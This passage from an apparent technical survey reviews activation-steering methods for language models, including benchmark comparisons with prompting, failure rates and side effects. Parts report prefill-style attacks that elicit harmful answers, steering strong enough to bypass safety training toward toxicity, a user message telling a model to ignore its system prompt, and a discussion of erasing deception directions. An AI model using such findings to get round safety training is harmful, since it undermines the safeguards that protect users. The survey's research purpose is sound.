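| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Scaled projection | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter and left the expression of four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, intact. Scaled projection did badly partly because a strength of 5 is far too high for it, but at strength 3 it barely changed toxicity (0.369). The switch only half succeeded, because toxicity fell but helpfulness didn't rise. These strengths also overshoot the covariance the theorem requires, which β = 1 would match exactly. The mathematics therefore gives a good direction for the edit, but the researchers still had to find a useful strength by experiment.

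### Preparing the model for steering

The methods so far look for a better edit. Another approach makes the model less sensitive to a crude one. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, first trained Llama 2 7B Chat to give its normal answers while a steering vector was active. They minimised

KL(p_v(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))

averaged over many vectors v and ordinary requests x. Here p_v gives the next-token probabilities with the vector, p gives the original model's probabilities without it, and KL measures how far apart the two are. If two tokens had equal probability and steering made them 90% and 10%, the KL would be 0.37. This training changes the model itself, through LoRA, so the model is not frozen until the steering begins.

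Because the training used almost only harmless requests, it did not stop the vector from working on attacks. The hardest attack gave the model the opening of a harmful answer to continue. It succeeded 92% of the time on the original model and 74% with strong steering. That steering also cut the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 6.53 to 4.67. The prepared model had the same 74% attack success rate and scored 5.17, so the method, called KL-then-steer, recovered only about a quarter of the loss. With weaker steering it recovered most of the loss, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time.

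More recently, *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a substitute for the MLP at the steering layer. The training rewards control over the target behaviour, preservation of other behaviours, and fidelity to the original when no steering is applied. The method then freezes the substitute and fits ordinary steering vectors on top. The target behaviour was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and the measured side effect was compliance with harmful requests. On safety datasets not used in training, harmful requests succeeded 14.4% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 42.5% for the same kind of vector on the original MLP. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate was 12.9%, compared with 35.0%.

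### Acting only when the concept appears

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering the original model only on prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged. This did about as well as KL-then-steer without the extra training. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, build the classifier into the adaptor. One vector, c, detects a kind of prompt, and another, v, changes the behaviour:

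h′ = h + f(h, c) · α · v

The function f is 1 if the similarity between h and its projection onto c passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The vector c is the direction along which hidden states from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones varied most. A search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether f is 1 above or below that threshold. Once a prompt meets the condition, the adaptor adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

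| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Adding the same refusal vector unconditionally made the models refuse harmless prompts too. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. In another experiment, the researchers made a model answer only one category of request and refuse the rest. This worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal opinions. A worried parent's question about how a poison works would be a harder case than either. When the condition is triggered by mistake, the adaptor steers at full strength.

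Conditions get more complicated with several goals at once. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each attribute, such as truthfulness or bias, its own vector θₜ and its own gate, between 0 and 1, for every token:

h′ = h + Σₜ σ(wₜ · h + bₜ) θₜ

Training their method, MAT-STEER, makes the edited states from bad answers resemble the states from good answers, comparing whole distributions and not just averages. Three penalties limit the damage:

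- The squares of the gates on good answers, so that the adaptor leaves good states alone.
- The sizes of the gates on bad answers, so that few attributes act on any one token.
- The squared cosines between the vectors, which pushes them toward right angles.

Finally, the method restores each hidden state to its original length.

The last penalty corresponds to the larger edit in the politeness example, where a push at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) leaves the reading along that direction unchanged. But the penalty protects the listed attributes only from one another. A skill that wasn't listed has no vector, so the penalty doesn't protect it. The gates are never exactly zero, so "sparse" means most of them are small.

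On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-STEER raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. It beat the next-best steering method by 2 to 4 percentage points on each test. Removing the sparsity penalty hurt performance more than removing any other component. Nguyen and colleagues checked general ability with written answers to the same truthfulness benchmark, which is weak evidence about unrelated skills such as arithmetic.

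### Changing fewer numbers, or moving a shorter distance

A steering vector normally changes every number in the hidden state. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 numbers across the whole model. Their method, AUSteer, compares pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each number is higher for the good one. A number that is higher in 90% of pairs scores 0.9, and one that is lower in 80% scores −0.8. With a strength of 1, the adaptor multiplies the first number by 1.9 and the second by 0.2. Counting makes scores comparable across layers, since the raw values tend to grow with depth.

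An experiment on Llama 2 7B with yes/no questions motivated AUSteer. Steering all 128 numbers from one attention head raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, but steering just one of them raised it to 74.5%, and steering some others lowered it. Averaged over five reasoning and maths tests, the better version of AUSteer scored 84.0% on Gemma 2 9B and 83.2% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 78.2% and 78.6% without steering. The best version of an older method that steers whole attention heads scored 82.1% and 80.8%. When 100 or fewer randomly chosen numbers were steered, Gemma scored only 79.1%.

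These results show that changing a few numbers can be enough to improve a task, but the main experiments did not measure whether the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact. A concept rarely corresponds to a single number, and in the politeness example, editing only the first number still lowers politeness by 1.2. Feng and colleagues also found that promoting useful numbers consistently worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones, which is a reason to specify a replacement for an unwanted behaviour whenever possible.

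*DIAL* (2026), published in October, instead limits how far the hidden state moves. At each token, a small network reads a written instruction and the most recent hidden states, and produces a direction u of length one and a threshold τ. Together they define a boundary, and the adaptor takes the shortest step across it:

h′ = h + max(τ − u · h, 0) · u

A state doesn't move if u · h is already at least τ. Otherwise, it moves a distance equal to the shortfall, τ − u · h. This is the shortest step that works, because moving a distance s can raise u · h by at most s. Suppose the first number in the politeness example should be at most 0.5. Then u is (−1, 0), τ is −0.5, and (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), with a politeness reading of 1.1. The state (0.2, 1) stays the same, whereas projection would have changed it. After this step, DIAL can partly or fully restore the state's original length.

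The user sets a level between 0.5 and 2, which moves the threshold. During training, the adaptor imitates a mixture of the model's own predictions with and without the instruction in the prompt, so that level 1 matches the effect of prompting and level 2 exaggerates it. On concepts outside the adaptor's training data, Gemma 2 9B scored 1.04 on AxBench at level 2, compared with 0.99 for FLAS, the earlier method based on a velocity field. The grade for expressing the concept rose smoothly from 0.20 at the lowest level to 1.42 at the highest, though high levels can make answers less coherent. These results are for steering toward an instruction. Training the adaptor to steer away from a style or topic remains future work, so the evidence that short steps preserve the rest doesn't yet cover removal.

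A small change to the hidden state can also have a large effect on the output. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the size of an edit by the KL divergence between the steered and original output probabilities, and edits the hidden state just before the model computes its token scores. LEACE partly addresses this problem because its edit has the smallest mean squared change under any fixed weighting of the hidden state's directions, including one based on how much each direction affects the output. But those weights probably differ from token to token, and no set of weights accurately describes the effect of a large edit.

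### Does removing a direction that predicts deception remove deception?

Suppose a linear classifier can tell deceptive answers from honest ones by a single direction in the hidden state. It is tempting to conclude that an adaptor which removes this direction will remove the deception. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The direction represents deception, and not something that accompanied it in the examples.
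2. The model uses this direction when it deceives.
3. The same information isn't available to the model in any other form.
4. Without the information, the model would be honest.

If every deceptive example also involves keeping a secret, the direction may mix deception with secrecy, just as an honesty vector can pick up brevity. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) study when such mixed concepts can be separated. They use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, and explain each difference in hidden states with as few concept changes as possible. They prove that this recovers the separate directions, up to their order and scale, under several conditions, mainly that the concepts are linear and that, for any two concepts, some pairs differ in one but not the other. So a researcher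 can collect examples of honest people keeping secrets and of deception that involves no secret, or subtract a control adaptor trained on matched neutral material. This works only for confusions that someone has thought of, which will never be all of them.

Even a pure deception direction might play no part in producing deceptive answers. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, its word predictions changed only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, even though classifiers detect part of speech best at earlier layers. Part of speech is not deception, and BERT is a small, old model, so the experiment doesn't show where deception matters in a current model. But it refutes the general rule that the best place to detect a concept is the best place to remove it.

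The premise that the model has no other source for the information is the hardest to establish, because linear erasure can leave nonlinear information behind. The best defence is that a frozen model was never trained against the eraser, so nothing has pushed its concept of deception into a form that linear methods miss. Belrose and colleagues raise that worry only for models trained with erasure in place. However, models also develop nonlinear representations without that pressure, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. An eraser also equalises the averages only on the examples used to fit it, so the averages could differ in a new kind of deceptive situation.

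Finally, removing a concept does not guarantee the opposite behaviour. As a mild example, MidSteer reduced toxicity without increasing helpfulness. Similarly, a model whose representation of deception has been erased might keep giving the same false answers for another reason, such as a common misconception in its training data. The erasure could also damage the model's ability to recognise a scam, follow the plot of a thriller, or refuse to write a phishing email, since it presumably uses the same representation for these tasks.

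Someone who wants to use such an adaptor can reply that none of these premises has to be certain, because the adaptor's effect can be measured. They can count the model's false statements in situations where lying is advantageous, and check separately whether it can still recognise a lie. Belrose and colleagues called for behavioural tests on concepts narrower than part of speech. If lies become rarer with the adaptor but not with a random direction, that result is the evidence for the adaptor. The original classifier's accuracy is then only the reason for trying this direction first.

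## Does it work as well as prompting?

In 2025, steering adaptors mostly did not work as well as prompting. The evidence came largely from the benchmark introduced in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.

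As mentioned earlier, an answer's score is the harmonic mean of its grades for concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scores zero if any of its grades is zero. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg, and the steered model replies with a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge. The grades are 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33 but have a harmonic mean of zero. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores zero. AxBench scores each answer before averaging, so a method that alternates between the essay and the recipe scores zero overall, even though its average grades are 1, 1 and 2.

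Since the grades are whole numbers, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, difference in means averaged 0.322, so at least two thirds of its answers must have scored 0 on at least one of the three criteria.

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering vector, ReFT-r1, which learns jointly to detect and produce a concept, scored 0.543. Difference in means scored 0.239, although it was among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into thousands of candidate features without labelled data, scored 0.165.

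The autoencoders scored poorly partly because of how their features were labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and got scores close to LoRA's but still below prompting's. They also suggest that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because the models were trained to follow instructions. That training helps explain why prompting wins, but the comparison is still useful to anyone choosing between the two methods, because they benefit from the training too.

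### A prompt as a change to hidden states

Heyman and Vandeputte asked what prompting does inside the model that steering vectors fail to do. They took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt, such as one asking for flattery. They ran the model over each answer with and without that prompt, then subtracted the hidden states token by token to get exactly what the prompt changed. In this sense a prompt has the same general form as an adaptor, h + δ, except that δ is a very complicated function of the text.

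In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy had the strongest effect at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn either sycophantic or neutral, and barely affected some other tokens. A steering vector can't reproduce this pattern. At the layer where it was added, the vector moved the hidden states further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, although later layers partly corrected this.

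Their replacement is the gated vector described earlier, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It relies on two assumptions:

- The prompt moves hidden states along a single direction.
- A token's hidden state before steering shows how far the prompt would move it.

The second assumption is plausible because how much a token attends to the prompt depends on a dot product between a vector computed from the token's hidden state and one computed from the prompt. If the prompt is fixed, this product depends only on the token's hidden state.

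Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, for a single attention head, changing one hidden state can exactly replace a prompt token. A head outputs a weighted average of values from the tokens it attends to. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 4, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 0. Together they have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. Changing the existing token's hidden state to give it weight 4 and value 1 produces the same output without the prompt token.

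This works if some change to the hidden state alters the token's weight without altering its value. However, the weight also depends on which token is attending, so a change that works for one attending token may not work for another. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch generally grew with prompt length. The proof holds all the other hidden states fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt throughout a model.

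Heyman and Vandeputte built two versions. The single-layer version has to produce the prompt's whole effect at one layer. The all-layer version has a gated vector at every layer, and training adjusts them all together. Each vector after the first acts on a state that the earlier ones have already changed.

They also compared two losses. The first is the mean squared error between the steered and the prompted hidden states, added up over the layers:

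Σₗ |hₗ(adaptor) − hₗ(prompt)|²

For the single-layer version, the sum covers the steered layer and all later ones. The second loss is the usual one for sample answers, which does not measure how the hidden states lead to those answers.

An adaptor trained to imitate a prompt can work better than the prompt itself. In the persona experiments below, the researchers trained the adaptor only on answers where the prompt had worked and the text was coherent, so it never learned from the prompt's failures.

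### The scores

The table shows AxBench scores on the concepts for layer 20. PSR and the all-layer fixed vectors were trained on hidden states.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not tested |
| Single-layer PSR | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
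| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| All-layer PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

All-layer PSR beat prompting on both models, but by only 0.045 on the 9B model. AxBench's rules also help the adaptors slightly, because each adaptor is scored at the best of several strengths for each concept, while the prompt gets one attempt, even though an engineer could try several prompts too.

On the 9B model, graded separately on each measure, the adaptor scored higher than prompting for the concept (1.20 against 1.06) but lower for relevance (1.74 against 1.86) and slightly lower for fluency. The concept and relevance differences were both larger on the 2B model, where the adaptor scored 1.06 for the concept against prompting's 0.72, and 1.43 for relevance against 1.76.

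On the 9B model, most of the improvement came from imitating the prompted hidden states and acting at every layer, and less came from the gate that motivated the design. A single fixed vector trained on hidden states scored 0.903, about the same as the gated one. Using fixed vectors at all layers raised the score to 1.053, and adding gates to those raised it by another 0.067. But on the 2B model, single-layer PSR did much better when trained on sample answers (0.618) than on hidden states (0.367).

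Gates mattered more when steering a single layer toward a persona. The researchers tried to make models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Because stronger steering can make answers less coherent, the researchers adjusted each adaptor's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared the trait scores. All the methods below except difference in means and prompting were trained on hidden states.

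| Trait score at the prompt's coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR beat prompting on all three models, by about a point on the Llama models and 12 points on Qwen. It also imitated the prompt closely. On Llama 3.2 3B, from layer 10 onward, it produced hidden states closer to those of the sycophancy prompt than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

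These results cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, and some evidence suggests that steering may have more trouble matching prompting in larger ones. Wu and colleagues tested RePS vectors at one layer of Gemma 3. On the 12B model, prompting scored 1.486 and RePS scored 1.230. On the 27B model, the scores were 1.547 and 1.269. None of these studies tested all-layer PSR on models of that size.

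### Format instructions, and using both together

Prompting did better when Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about form, such as answering in JSON, avoiding commas or writing in Hindi. A script, rather than a language model, checks whether the answers comply. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best adaptor, all-layer PSR trained on sample answers. That adaptor's answers were also less coherent, scoring 82.3 against 94.8 for prompting. Training it on hidden states instead gave almost the same success rate, 71.3%, without the loss of coherence.

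The scores were closer on the three smaller models. All-layer PSR scored 69.0% against prompting's 72.5% on Phi-3 mini, 68.7% against 66.8% on Gemma 2 2B, and 61.1% against 61.8% on Mistral 7B.

The researchers think the adaptor falls short because it can only move hidden states along one direction. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the error between the adaptor's hidden states and the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt changes the states in ways that no multiple of a single vector can match. They propose trying modules of higher rank.

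Part of the gap is due to missing details. Five of the instruction types include a detail, such as how many sections to write, but an adaptor trained for "write in sections" doesn't encode the number the user wants. Without those five types, all-layer PSR beat prompting on the three smaller models by 5 to 11 points. On Gemma 2 9B it still scored lower than prompting, 78.1% to 85.4%, so missing details explain about half of the original gap there.

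Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction. The PSR results are for the single-layer version, trained on sample answers.

| | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR only | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompt only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

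Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral, 2 to 4 on Phi-3 mini and Gemma 2 2B, and hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B. Combining the prompt with even a fixed vector at one layer improved on the prompt alone by 6 to 16 points, although the vector by itself did almost nothing on three of the four models. Perhaps the prompt brings the model close to complying, and a small intervention is then enough. The experiment didn't include a more forceful prompt, which might achieve some of the same gain without steering.

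### Why fine-tuning scored so low

LoRA scored 0.602 on Gemma 2 9B, well below prompting and below its score on the 2B model. This is surprising given how well it did on the reasoning tasks described earlier. It may be partly because AxBench gives LoRA only 72 sample answers per concept. LoRA and full fine-tuning also had no adjustable strength in the original comparison, whereas the steering vectors could use the best of 14 strengths.

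Better training helped LoRA on Gemma 2 2B but not much on Gemma 2 9B. With the RePS loss and an adjustable strength, LoRA scored 0.793 on the 2B model, above prompting, and 0.631 on the 9B model. Steering vectors trained with the same loss did worse than LoRA on the 2B model but better on the 9B. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA might do better with a more thorough search for settings. So AxBench gives a fair reason to prefer an adaptor over LoRA for inserting a concept from a few dozen examples. It is a poor guide to fine-tuning with thousands of examples, and its result for full fine-tuning rests on just 20 concepts and the 2B model.

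### Which behaviours favour steering

Asking for a topic by name is close to the ideal case for prompting. Zhu and Zhu compared prompting with steering on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, applying the steering either in short bursts or throughout the answer. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the final answer in plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency. If that is right, steering is most useful when a request goes against what the model tends to do.

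Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found a similar split between tasks. Their method starts from a difference in means and filters out directions along which other concepts also vary. On AxBench, prompting still scored higher, with 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B. On truthfulness, personality and emotion, the steering vectors outperformed prompting on all three models tested.

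The truthfulness result probably overstates steering's advantage over prompting. On Gemma, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was 79.5 with no intervention, 92.2 with steering and 71.9 with prompting. Prompting was a weak baseline here, since it lowered the score. The prompts in this study were short instructions, whereas AxBench has a language model write a prompt for each concept.

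The effect of a prompt can also fade over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B over 20 turns on five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept. That share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their steering vectors. With ordinary difference-in-means vectors, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model became repetitive, so how well steering lasts depends on the quality of the vector.

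Steering also has an advantage over prompting when the user tries to override the system prompt. When users made no such attempt, Wu and colleagues found prompting better than RePS vectors at keeping a concept out of answers (1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B). They then trained vectors to suppress 20 simple rules about the output, and added a user message telling the model to ignore its system prompt. The prompt's score fell to 0.275, while the vector scored 0.734. Prompting got steadily worse from the 2B model to the 27B model, since a model that is better at following instructions also follows the attacker's. But the vectors' advantage depended on the layer, and at the worse of the two layers tested in each Gemma 2 model, they did worse than the prompt.

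### What AxBench leaves out

Most of the AxBench comparisons use Gemma 2 models from 2024 with 2 or 9 billion parameters. Prompting improved much more than ReFT-r1 did between those two sizes, so a narrow win at 9B may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

AxBench's concepts all come from one list, the machine-written labels of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma. Wu and colleagues warn in the AxBench paper that these labels lean toward particular words and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that nobody organised the concepts by subject or level of detail, and that the test instructions were sampled at random rather than designed to test each concept. Few users want a model to mention apple trees in an answer about tax, though this is convenient to test, and success at it is weak evidence that steering can make a model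 more honest.

AxBench uses a language model as the judge that grades answers. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench answers, and their ratings ranked five methods in the same order as the judge's, though the judge was stricter about fluency. That supports using the judge to compare steering methods. None of the answers came from a prompted model, so the study doesn't test whether people would agree with the judge when comparing prompting with steering.

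None of the three grades covers correctness, so a factually wrong answer can earn full marks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also measured knowledge, mathematics and safety. It found that no steering method, including all-layer PSR, expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects.

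## When does it fail, and what else does it change?

A steering vector can increase the wanted behaviour on average but still reduce it on many inputs. Suppose a vector raises the score for that behaviour by 3 on two thirds of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is +1.67, which hides the drop on a third of inputs.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested difference-in-means vectors on two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and opinions. As Braun recounts, the vectors' effects varied widely from one question to the next, and on a significant share of questions they reduced the behaviour they were meant to increase. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens,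 such as "A" over "B", even when the training data contained both equally often.

The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty depended more on the behaviour, or the questions about it, than on the model. The vectors also had less effect when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt. The vectors transferred best where steering was least needed because the model already showed the behaviour without it.

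### How often steering goes the wrong way

Braun studied the same problem on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 behaviours. One question offers $10 now or $100 after a week, and choosing the $10 counts as short-sighted. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. The score for a question is

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

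where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. The effect of steering is m with the vector minus m without it. If steering raises the matching answer from 2 to 3 and the other answer from 1 to 2.5, then m falls from 1 to 0.5, and the question has moved the wrong way.

Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and a vector with no systematic effect would be expected to give 50%. Depending on how Braun wrote the training examples, the six most steerable behaviours as a group had an average effect of 2.12 to 3.15, with shifts the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of their questions. For the six least steerable behaviours, the share was around half. These counts include shifts of any size, and a small shift won't always change which answer the model picks.

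### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun found two measures that predict how well a behaviour can be steered, and both need only the hidden states used to build the vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the vector v and the individual differences dᵢ that it averages:

(1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average of (3, 0) and an agreement of 0.95, while (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an average of (1, 0) and an agreement of only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but the second pair mostly cancels out when averaged. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to show larger effects and have fewer questions moving the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant.

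The cancellation also makes the averaged vector shorter than the differences that went into it. A typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their agreement would be exactly one divided by this ratio, or roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the differences are far from sharing a single direction.

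The other measure is separability. Braun projected every hidden state onto the line along v, which turns it into one number, and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(Var₊ + Var₋))

Like Kunda and colleagues' score for choosing a layer, d′ compares the gap between the two averages with the spread around them. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of overlap. Higher d′ also predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups often overlapped along v even though a classifier could separate them fully along another direction, so the averaged vector was a poor summary of a difference that the model did represent.

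More data of the same kind would not help much. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Rewriting the prompts didn't make steering reliable either. When Braun added explicit instructions to the training examples, the differences agreed much more in direction, and vectors from ten pairs were already nearly parallel to the full one. But in each of the seven prompt formats, between 29% and 43% of test questions still moved the wrong way. Directional agreement helps to predict which behaviours will steer well, and Braun suspects this is because both agreement and steerability depend on whether the model represents the behaviour along one direction.

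If so, the remedy is an adaptor that can push different inputs in different directions. Braun tested only fixed vectors on one model. Braun expects the predictors to apply to other fixed vectors but is unsure about more flexible adaptors.

### Control and quality in written summaries

A shift in the score of one answer token is weak evidence of how steering affects several sentences of text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian therefore tested difference-in-means vectors on summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025). They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property (topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity), they built a vector from 100 contrasting pairs and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

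The table shows average scores for the smallest Llama model on news stories. The encouraging prompt asks for the property in words. Lower reading-difficulty scores mean simpler text, which was the aim.

| | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
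| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vectors had about as much effect as the prompt. At strength 2, they had a far larger effect on topic and sentiment, but strengths above 2 substantially damaged the text on every model. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the target property, such as good news to make a summary more positive. This happened more when changing sentiment than when changing readability. At still higher strengths, the text repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more worrying, because a summary that contains them can still be fluent and on topic.

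Toxicity, by contrast, barely rose until the steering strength reached about 2, and on Llama 8B text quality started falling sharply above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which steering can bypass only at strengths that also badly degrade the text.

Steering Qwen 32B toward toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it toward negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. Overlap between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry alone, because the dot product of two unit vectors is the same in either order. The likelier explanation is that toxic text is usually negative, while most negative text isn't toxic.

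Larger models stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones. They also responded better to prompts, which gave about as much control as steering with almost no loss of quality. The best compromise was to combine prompting with moderate steering. On Gemma 12B, shifting the sentiment score by about 0.5 took a steering strength of 1.5 without a prompt and 0.5 with a matching one.

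### Side effects of 23 methods

Steering might disturb more than fluency and topic. In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, and applied it to 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The tests used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and targeted 500 concepts of the kind AxBench uses, with 72 pairs of training answers for each, although full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts.

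One of the 15 measures is AxBench's grade for expressing the concept. Three others cover performance in other languages, the amount of training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters. The other eleven are side effects:

| Group | Measures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Fluency | 1/11 |
| Abilities | Relevance to the instruction, compliance with checkable instructions, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics | 5/11 |
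| Safety and reliability | Harmful answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, two measures of social bias, truthfulness | 5/11 |

For each measure, the researchers divide how much it worsened from the unsteered model by the measure's range. If fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.8 on its 0-to-2 scale, it contributes 0.1. The composite score is the unweighted average of the eleven results, so a score of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

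This score is the basis for the earlier finding that no steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without greater side effects. All-layer PSR, for example, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. It reached levels of concept expression that the prompt did not, so it may still suit someone who needs those levels and can accept the greater side effects.

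Equal weighting is debatable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 89% and 92%. The ranking is fairly robust, but a developer who cares about only one or two side effects should look at those directly.

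The size of the composite score is less informative than its ranking. If an adaptor made a model answer half of all harmful requests that it used to refuse, and changed nothing else, the adaptor's composite score would be only 0.045. Improvements also cancel losses, as when an adaptor makes a model refuse more requests of every kind and gains on one safety measure what it loses on another.

Methods that learn their adaptor by gradient descent generally gave a better balance than directions computed from averages or other statistics. The researchers attribute this to averaged directions having had no feedback about their effect on the output. Some computed directions had almost no effect on these concepts. In the English part of the language test on the 9B model, spherical steering raised concept expression by 0.03 points, the same as a control built from randomly divided examples, and AUSteer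 lowered it by 0.01. AUSteer's own experiments mostly measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it shows that a method's success on one kind of task predicts little about its success on another.

Weak steering sometimes improved results on an unrelated test. On the 2B model, adding some vectors at small positive strengths raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while reversing them removed the gain or lowered accuracy below the unsteered level. The concepts these vectors represent probably overlap inside the model with the abilities MMLU tests, because the sign would not have mattered if any small disturbance helped.

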